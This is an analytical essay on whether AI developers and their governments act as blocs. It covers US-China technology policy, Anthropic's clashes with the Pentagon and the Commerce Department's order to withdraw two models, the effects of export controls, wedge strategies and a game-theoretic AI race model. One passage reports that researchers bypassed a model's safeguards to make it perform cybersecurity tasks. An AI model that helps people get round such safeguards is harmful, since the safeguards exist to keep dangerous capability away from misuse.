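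Zhang counts Anthropic as part of this complex because of its Pentagon contract and its work with OpenAI and Google against distillation. The article appeared on 27 April 2026, two months after Trump had publicly turned on Anthropic, but Zhang does not mention the dispute. Zhang does recognize other American disagreements, and expects the two US parties to fight over technology policy.

Cai Cuihong, also of Fudan, distinguishes the actors much more carefully in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Cai says the Pentagon concentrates on worst cases, while the Commerce Department also worries about American companies losing foreign markets. Nvidia wants to keep selling chips to China, Anthropic wants strict controls, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposes a ban on Chinese models. Despite these differences, Cai finds a "very stable consensus" that China is America's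 main competitor in AI. This shared goal is very general, and Nvidia and Anthropic draw opposite conclusions from it.

Wang's *Absolute dominance* reports that some Chinese writers study the beliefs of American technology leaders as a guide to Washington's strategy. This is reasonable when those leaders hold office, but Americans have similarly tried to infer Beijing's plans from Liang Wenfeng's interviews, with poor results. *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, criticises one Chinese essay for crudely comparing Silicon Valley's right-wing investors with DeepSeek.

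### Europe's dependence

European assessors worry more about having no alternative to American technology than about an American plan against them. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, written for the European Commission, found that about 70% of foundational AI models since 2017 had come from the United States. Three American companies held more than 65% of Europe's cloud market.

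American law gives Washington some control over those services. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant or similar order can demand data that an American provider stores abroad. In June 2025 French senators asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never hand over French citizens' data without French approval. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. Remler makes the same kind of argument about Chinese companies, that the law matters even if nobody has yet used it.

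OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, says the heads of Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia are seeking closer ties with Trump while the American public grows more sceptical of their companies. It treats the alignment as recent because the industry had sided with the Democrats for years. A European government that expects the alignment to end still has to plan for the laws, which would remain in force.

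### Contracts, bans and shared information

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $800 million in total with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A month earlier the US Army had sworn in senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as part-time lieutenant colonels. The US government and the country's best-known developers announced these ties themselves, whereas McFaul and colleagues had to search thousands of Chinese notices for similar evidence and found mostly little-known suppliers.

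Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes some AI developers using the idea of a race with China to lobby for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. These companies wanted different things, and several stood to profit from what they asked for, so their lobbying is better evidence that they acted in parallel than that they shared a plan.

Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers is harder to explain by profit. In September 2025 the company stopped serving businesses more than 50% owned by Chinese entities, wherever they were based, and an executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Accepting such a loss can be a sign that a company and its government are acting as a bloc, but nobody has published a government request for the ban. Anthropic's leaders had argued for years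 that China should not lead in AI, so they may have acted on their own beliefs.

The best evidence of unity is the response to distillation, the copying of one model's abilities by training another on its outputs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, yet they have worked together to detect Chinese distillation, and government agencies have joined the effort. They share a goal and adjust their actions to one another, so on this issue they are a bloc by the definition used here. Nobody has found comparable evidence of unity among the six Chinese companies accused of the copying.

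### The order to withdraw two models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

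The US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply and could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. Officials had apparently learned that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same.

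Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains the directive's probable legal basis. The Commerce Department can send a company a private letter saying it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly. Lawfare calls the directive the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and a blog essay for the Harvard Law Review says the export regulations fit the case awkwardly.

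After about two weeks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after agreeing to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations.

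The Commerce Department's letter was a clear case of government direction. For Chinese AI developers, the closest equivalents are the block on Manus's sale and the instructions about Nvidia chips. The June order is also evidence against Zhang's theory of capture, because companies that controlled the government would be unlikely to let it shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Officials were prepared to restrict both Anthropic and OpenAI, if not equally, which counts against defending that theory on the grounds that Anthropic was out of favour and its competitors were not. On 22 June OpenAI updated a cybersecurity model that rivalled Mythos, and officials reacted little, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). But Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that four days later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from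 the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted.

PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that some people in the industry wished for a return to Biden-era regulation. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October analysis, refers in its title to a "de facto" licensing system, whose framework the government had still not published.

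### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another department, the Pentagon. It had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

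Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually keeps for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon sent two letters invoking different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). In late March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, blocked the wider ban on Claude, but in April the appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon continue to exclude it. Defence contractors could use Claude except in work for the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk.

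In August Lin ruled the designation before her unlawful. She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

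All this time, the Commerce Department kept an agreement with Anthropic to test its models before release. The simplest explanation is that the two departments wanted different things from the company.

The American military could still get advanced AI after its quarrel with Anthropic, because OpenAI was willing to supply it. A Chinese defence planner could therefore be quite wrong about Anthropic's loyalty and still estimate the Pentagon's capabilities correctly. But the planner would be wrong to expect every American developer to accept the same military uses.

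### Nvidia, regulators and competitors

Chip sales divide American companies more than military work does. Nvidia attacked the Biden administration's export limits in January 2025, and in May the Trump administration said it would rescind them. Nvidia then lobbied to sell its chips to China and won permission to sell the H200. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly compared such sales to giving nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, but the investment did not mean that the companies shared policy goals.

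Federal and state officials have also pursued the developers. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same month, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press. The federal investigation is weak evidence against a bloc, since Beijing has fined Alibaba and sent officials to question DeepSeek while supporting both companies. The state suits are stronger evidence, because state attorneys general do not answer to the president.

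### American methods applied to American companies

A Chinese analyst could find an American bloc by borrowing some of the arguments that Americans have used about China.

| Argument about a Chinese company | The same argument about American companies |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon listed Alibaba because of its affiliation with a ministry that has military connections | Anthropic and OpenAI have testing agreements with the Commerce Department, and both signed Pentagon contracts |
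| House committee chairmen inferred a strategy of dependence from Beijing's call for open models with international influence | The White House's 2025 AI plan calls for exporting American chips, models and standards to allies |
| Remler argued that no Chinese company can refuse the party | Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of an order |
| Graylin called DeepSeek "partially state-owned" when the state's reported stake was about 0.3% | The US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 |

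All four comparisons are accurate, but they would mislead the analyst about Anthropic, which by March 2026 was suing the department it was said to serve. The US government's stake in Intel is larger than the Chinese state's share of DeepSeek, but it came without a board seat. The White House plan shows that officials want American AI to spread, but OpenAI and Google would be selling abroad anyway.

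Under stricter methods, the answer varies more by issue. American developers and agencies act as a bloc against distillation. Some developers willingly work with the Pentagon, but Anthropic publicly opposed it over military work. They do not act as a bloc on chip sales, because Nvidia and Anthropic want opposite policies and the government has changed its own. An analyst would therefore find more published evidence of coordination among American developers than among Chinese ones, and much more of conflict.

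### Courts, the press and the right to refuse

American officials can reply that the United States has independent courts, a free press and companies that can refuse government demands, so a law that resembles Beijing's may work differently in practice. The Pentagon case supports much of this. Anthropic refused a demand, kept refusing after the president had taken a side, and won one of its two lawsuits, whereas Ant and Didi gave way once China's leadership had decided against them. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work but was worth more than $900 billion in June, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026).

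The June order supports it much less. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government had used export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". If that is true, Anthropic resisted an informal request but obeyed as soon as it became a legal order. The two sides settled the matter privately in 19 days, so no judge decided whether the order was lawful. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic waited more than five months for Lin's final ruling. Courts that slow may do little to deter a government that needs a model switched off for only a few weeks.

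American judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Secrecy can weaken the courts further. In 2007 Yahoo refused an order to help American intelligence agencies with surveillance, and the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost in a secret court in 2008, and most of the documents became public only in 2014. Yahoo did get a hearing, and no one has documented one for a Chinese company facing an intelligence request. But foreign assessors at the time could not have known that Yahoo had objected.

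The press made the biggest difference in June, when Anthropic published its objections to the US government's order the same day and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders backed it in an open letter. Chinese founders rarely criticise an order from Beijing in public. A Chinese analyst who finds no sign of a quarrel between an American developer and Washington therefore has fairly good evidence that they agree, much better evidence than an American analyst has from finding no sign of one between DeepSeek and Beijing. The US government itself has disclosed less. It did not publish the June order, and the White House said it would keep the review framework secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

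None of these protections did much for Europeans. The order caused panic in Europe over dependence on American AI, according to MEXC's *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (2026), a reposted newsletter. European customers lost both models because the order was aimed at foreigners. Anthropic had publicly opposed it, which would have reassured anyone who feared a joint plan with Washington, but that didn't help a hospital or ministry that needed the model that week.

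## How the judgement changes what happens

A government usually has to act before it can be sure whether a rival's developers and ministries form a bloc. How sure it needs to be depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do, and on whether its own action would create or break up a bloc. Sanctions on an independent company, for example, may lead that company to seek its government's help.

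### How much evidence is enough

Suppose officials are deciding whether to restrict a foreign developer. Restricting an independent company would do 1 unit of harm, and sparing a company that was acting with a hostile government would do 4. If p is the probability that the company and the government act as a bloc, the expected harm is 1 − p from restricting the company and 4p from sparing it. Restriction does less expected harm when 1 − p is less than 4p, which happens when p is above 20%.

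A measure is justified if the chance of a bloc exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the harm of wrongly assuming a bloc, divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of wrongly assuming there is none. It therefore varies with the measure. If closer monitoring of an innocent company causes only 0.1 units of harm, a 3% chance of a bloc is enough to justify it. If cutting off the company's chips causes 3 units, the chance has to exceed 43%.

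This calculation assumes that the company's loyalties stay the same whatever officials do. Suppose instead that restrictions drive half of all independent companies into a bloc with their government, and that facing a bloc, even a well-understood one, costs 6 more than facing none. Wrongly restricting a company now costs 1 plus half of 6, or 4. The two mistakes are equally expensive, and the threshold rises from 20% to 50%. If restrictions drove only a tenth of independent companies into a bloc, it would rise to 29%. (Where a bloc already exists, officials pay the 6 whatever they do, so it doesn't affect the choice.)

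The feedback can also make a mistaken policy look correct. For example, if officials restrict 100 companies, of which 20 were already acting with their government, and the restrictions lead half of the other 80 to do the same, officials will later find a bloc of 60 companies. They may conclude that they had been too trusting, even though their own policy caused 40 of the 60 to join.

The size of this effect is unknown. Restrictions may also leave companies smaller and poorer, which would make any resulting bloc less dangerous. An assessor therefore needs evidence on how far restrictions push a company towards the state and how much they weaken it.

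### The backlash argument

Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue in *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (*International Security*, 2022) that China and the richer democracies are in a security dilemma over companies. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps make another feel threatened and respond in kind. The usual examples involve weapons, but this one began with changes in how China governed its own economy.

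In this account, the 2007–09 financial crisis, unrest at home and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American spying made China's leaders feel insecure. They responded by putting party cells into more private firms, having state funds buy small stakes, passing laws that oblige companies to help with security work, and punishing tycoons who criticised them. Pearson and colleagues call the result "party-state capitalism", in which political control matters more than growth. Foreign governments could no longer tell where the state ended and a company began, so they restricted Chinese companies in general. Beijing then saw more reason to rely on itself.

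Computer chips are an example of this sequence. From 2013 Beijing steered state and private money into buying foreign chip companies. The US committee that reviews foreign investment approved two such purchases in 2015, for $640 million and $1.9 billion. In December 2016 President Obama blocked a third purchase, of the German equipment maker Aixtron's American business, and the Treasury cited the buyer's backing from a fund supported by the Chinese government. In 2018 Congress extended the reviews to small stakes in sensitive technology, and Chinese investment in American technology fell almost to zero. That September, Xi Jinping said it was "not a bad thing" to have to be self-reliant if other countries blocked access to technology.

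Some foreign officials wrote into their rules the assumption that Chinese companies and the Chinese state act as one. In 2016 the European Commission decided to treat all Chinese state-owned companies in a sector as one entity when reviewing their deals. In 2019 Australia's investment review board planned closer scrutiny of private Chinese buyers on the grounds that there "is no such thing as a private company in China". Under such a rule, a Chinese company gains nothing abroad by keeping its distance from the Communist Party.

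Pearson and colleagues make a strong case that Chinese policy provoked much of the foreign reaction. They point out that American business mostly opposed the restrictions, so lobbying by competitors cannot explain them. But some of the suspicion came before most of the Chinese laws said to have provoked it. In 2012, a House committee urged American companies to avoid Huawei.

The article gives less evidence that the foreign reaction then pushed Chinese companies towards the state. The party had begun tightening its control before most of the restrictions, for domestic reasons that the article describes. It quotes the head of the search company Sogou, who predicted that companies and the state would be "fused together" and that anyone who wanted to go another way would find it painful. But he was describing pressure from Beijing, which the company might have felt without any American sanctions.

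The dilemma has also changed US policy. A State Department adviser complained that China's national champions were forcing Washington into "a more intrusive set of government policies". American politicians began to favour state investment in technology, much as Western governments had copied Japan's supposed model in the 1980s. The US government's later stake in Intel gave Chinese observers reason to wonder how separate American companies were from the state.

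### What the Entity List did to companies

The best measurements of the effects of restrictions come from companies on the Entity List. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) started with 1,227 listed Chinese organisations and found enough financial data for 2012 to 2024 on 149 of them. They compared the change in these companies' results after listing with the change at unlisted companies in the same industries over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, helps avoid counting an industry-wide slump as an effect of listing.

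| Measure | Average change after listing |
|---|---|
| Revenue | down 58% |
| Cash | down 51% |
| Total assets | down 36% |
| Employees | down 33% |
| Profit and solvency | no statistically significant change |

The listed companies shrank but mostly seemed able to pay their debts. The evidence on debt is weak, because the study included only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing, which excludes any that quickly went bankrupt. Albertson and colleagues also could not see whether listed companies had moved business into new affiliates. If many did, the fall in revenue overstates the damage.

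Listing a company also affects companies that are not on the list. In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng matched listed Chinese companies to their suppliers and tracked the suppliers' share prices from ten days before each announcement to ten days after. Chinese suppliers' shares gained 3.48% relative to what the market would have predicted, and American suppliers' shares lost 2.93%. Investors apparently expected orders to move from American suppliers to Chinese ones. Albertson and colleagues review research which found that American suppliers of a newly listed company stopped exporting to other Chinese customers too. An independent Chinese company could therefore lose a supplier because of something another company did.

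Liu and colleagues also found that the listed companies' Chinese suppliers and competitors patented more inventions afterwards, and that state-owned firms led the increase. This is fairly close to the feedback in the decision problem, since the sanctions seem to have strengthened the state's part of the industry. But it doesn't show that private companies moved closer to the government. State-owned firms may simply have made the parts that were now in demand, or had more money for research.

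Subsidies would tie companies to their government more directly, but the clearest findings on this concern Russia. Some Russian companies under sanctions imported less but increased their revenue and capital. Researchers attribute this to government subsidies, contracts and loans. If Beijing compensates listed Chinese companies in the same way, they will depend on it more. Their revenue has fallen sharply on average, which suggests that any such help has not made up for their losses.

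Researchers disagree about whether companies do more research after being listed under export controls. *Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared listed companies with similar unlisted ones and concluded that the controls stimulated innovation. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) also used matched companies, for 2015 to 2022, and found that listing raised neither research spending nor research intensity. Some patent data show that listed companies' inventions declined in both number and quality.

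The different measures may explain part of this. Research intensity is usually research spending divided by revenue, so it doubles if a company's sales halve while its research spending stays the same. A company can also file more patents without inventing more. Even if a listed company does more research, it has not necessarily moved closer to its government, since it might be trying to replace American parts on its own initiative.

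The evidence that listing weakens companies is much better than the evidence that it drives them to the state. The threshold for a severe measure should therefore be somewhat higher than 20%, but nobody has measured the second effect well enough to justify 50%.

### Companies that still hope to get off a list

A company's response to being listed may depend on whether it thinks it can get off the list. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, the request Graylin and colleagues heard most often was to remove Chinese companies from American lists. Alibaba and Tencent, both on the Pentagon's 1260H list, were lobbying against designations they considered unjustified. Huawei, on the Entity List since 2019, had privately accepted that its status was permanent and was not asking for removal.

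Alibaba therefore still has a reason to avoid military contracts that would weaken its case, while Huawei no longer does. The contrast suggests that telling a company what it would have to do to be removed could easily reduce the feedback. It doesn't prove that permanent sanctions push companies towards the state, because Huawei may have been closer to it from the start. Graylin proposes a reversible trial in which Washington removes a few less sensitive companies on conditions. Sceptics object that this would give China real capability in exchange for goodwill. Their objection is stronger for the Entity List, which controls exports, than for the 1260H list, which mainly restricts business with Pentagon contractors.

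Companies would also have to believe the offer. After breaking sanctions on Iran, the Chinese telecoms company ZTE regained access to the American market by paying a fine and accepting American monitoring. Washington later restricted it again over the security of 5G networks. Both decisions may have been justified, but another company could conclude that co-operation would help it for only a few years.

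### Dividing rivals instead

A wedge strategy is a policy meant to divide rivals or keep them from uniting. The political scientist Timothy Crawford argues that rewards usually work better than threats. In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011), he calls the most effective approach "selective accommodation", in which the divider offers concessions to a lesser opponent to keep it out of the main opponent's camp. Germany did this in 1939 by making a pact with the Soviet Union before invading Poland. Britain tried to keep Italy away from Germany in the late 1930s and failed.

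Izumikawa replies that threats have divided alliances often enough to cast doubt on this claim. In Izumikawa's theory, states also prefer rewards but turn to coercion when they see a grave threat. The obvious test is the Soviet Union and China, but Dulles's theory that pressure would separate them remains unproven. *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee, 2022) summarises a discussion in which one panellist thought the United States had succeeded by using pressure first and then rewards.

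A report by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American defence research group, was introduced at the same event. It examined six attempts by China or Russia to draw allies away from the United States between 2013 and 2021. The only clear success was Russia's sale of weapons to Turkey, which divided Turkey from the rest of NATO. Chinese pressure on Australia pushed it closer to the United States. The researchers concluded that rewards generally worked better than threats, but six cases are too few to settle this, particularly as governments often turn to threats only after rewards have failed.

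Crawford suggests that a government considering a wedge ask five questions:

- Who is the main adversary, and whom does it want to move?
- How much harder would the adversary be to deal with if the target joined it?
- Can it offer the target more than the adversary can, on what the target cares about most, and deliver it alone and soon?
- Does it want to win the target over, or only keep it neutral?
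- Will its own allies go along?

### How G42 chose American chips

Washington used both threats and rewards with the Abu Dhabi AI company G42. G42 had bought equipment from Huawei and invested in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. American officials feared that advanced technology would reach China through G42 and pressed it to choose a side. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The next month the chairman of the House select committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. By February 2024 G42's investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings.

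The rewards came more slowly. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, under an agreement that gave both governments security assurances. In May 2025 President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced a huge data-centre campus that G42 would build. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips.

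Washington was in a strong position on most of Crawford's questions. G42 mattered because the Emirates had money, energy and a possible route for chips into China. G42 most wanted Nvidia's chips. China had nothing as good to offer, and Nvidia needed an American licence to sell its best chips to the Emirates. Washington's aim was also modest, since it wanted G42 to give up Chinese suppliers and investments but did not require the Emirates to stop trading with China.

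It is hard to say how much the threats contributed. G42 might have given up Huawei for the chips alone, and Trump had other reasons to approve the sales, including the Emirates' promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Security worries also remained, because American officials still had to check where the chips went.

G42 could do what it had agreed to partly because it was close to its government. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, was the Emirates' national security adviser, so Washington did not have to persuade the company and the state separately.

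Using a reward to split a Chinese developer from its government would be much harder. The founders of Manus agreed to sell to Meta for more than most governments could give a start-up, and Beijing still made them reverse the sale. An offer can divide two governments if one of them is free to accept it, but a company within reach of its own government may not have that freedom.

### A model of the race

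Officials also worry that competition will make developers careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, in which several teams try to be first to build a very powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care which team succeeds if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

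In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all the teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s times e, so the gain per unit of safety cut is se/µ. The loss per unit is 1/n, because the cut adds to the risk of disaster only if the team wins. No team wants to change its safety when the gain and loss are equal, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

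With µ set to 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always makes a disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large, because then only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

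Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind. This result does not imply that governments would be safer if they knew less about who makes a rival's decisions, because it concerns knowledge of capabilities.

The model cannot show what happens when a team is wrong about its rivals' unity, because it assumes that all teams know n and e. Putting mistaken beliefs into the formula gives mixed results. Suppose an American developer faces four mildly hostile Chinese ones, so that n is 5 and e is 0.5. In the simplest case, it would choose a safety level of 0.4. If it wrongly believed that it faced one very hostile Chinese bloc, with n at 2 and e at 1, it would choose 0.5. The mistake would make it more careful because it would think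 it had fewer teams to beat. With only two Chinese competitors, the same mistake would lower its safety level from 0.67 to 0.5. Neither pair of numbers describes an equilibrium, since the Chinese developers would respond to what they saw.

The model also has no governments, so no ministry can order two developers to merge or make one of them run more tests. Every team has the same enmity towards every other, although a Chinese developer might mind losing to an American company more, or less, than losing to another Chinese one. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that one could refine the model by adding unequal enmity or uncertainty about rivals' safety.

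### Promises that depend on developers

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could agree to take more care than they would when racing. But a government can promise only what it can make its developers do, so how far a rival government and its developers act as a bloc affects which agreements are worth seeking.

Trump and Xi set modest goals when they met in Washington in September 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. They planned the next exchange for November but announced no limits on developers. Trump said afterwards that the United States would not slow down and that, because it was ahead, he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News'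 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Even a channel for reporting incidents requires some control over companies, because a government can't report an accident it hasn't heard about. The Chinese internet regulator, for instance, seems to have learned from Anthropic, not from DeepSeek, where DeepSeek might be sending its customers' requests. Each government would need a rule requiring its developers to report incidents quickly, and some way to find out when they hadn't.

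A limit on training would be much harder to promise. The Chinese government can forbid a project and send inspectors, but Chinese developers train some of their best models on rented chips abroad. The US government can act quickly, as it did against Anthropic in June, but American companies can challenge its orders in court. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably ask whether an American promise would survive a lawsuit or the next election. The people Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai were willing to co-operate on AI but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

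A united rival is more dangerous in a conflict but may be easier to make a deal with. If Beijing fully controlled its developers, it could promise that none of them would train a certain kind of model. Since its control is partial, it may break a promise without meaning to. Chinese contacts told Graylin, for instance, that Beijing was willing to push its companies to compete less aggressively abroad. Local officials might undermine that effort, because their superiors judge them partly on jobs and tax revenue.

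Foreign demands can also create the state control over developers that foreigners fear. When American officials asked Chinese regulators in July to act against distillation, they were in effect asking the Chinese government to monitor more closely how its developers used foreign models and to punish some of those developers. If it agreed, American companies might lose less to copying, and Chinese developers would have less independence. That may be worthwhile, but an assessor should not later treat the new supervision as proof that the developers had been following orders before it began.

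Graylin reports that speakers at the conference took the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model. In it, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to avoid collisions and misunderstandings, although both governments expected to remain adversaries. An AI version could define types of incident, a common reporting form and when a report is urgent. But naval captains follow state orders, while most AI developers are private companies. This difference may matter less in China, because Graylin found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance with government rules. They would probably follow a reporting rule, though some might do only the minimum.

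The agreement would also need to cover breaches by companies. If a Chinese developer hid an accident, an American official who assumed that China acted as a bloc would conclude that the Chinese government had cheated. A Chinese official could make the same mistake about an American developer defying Washington. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance how quickly each must investigate a company's breach and what penalty each must impose. Each could then judge the other by its response, without having to establish who had ordered the breach.
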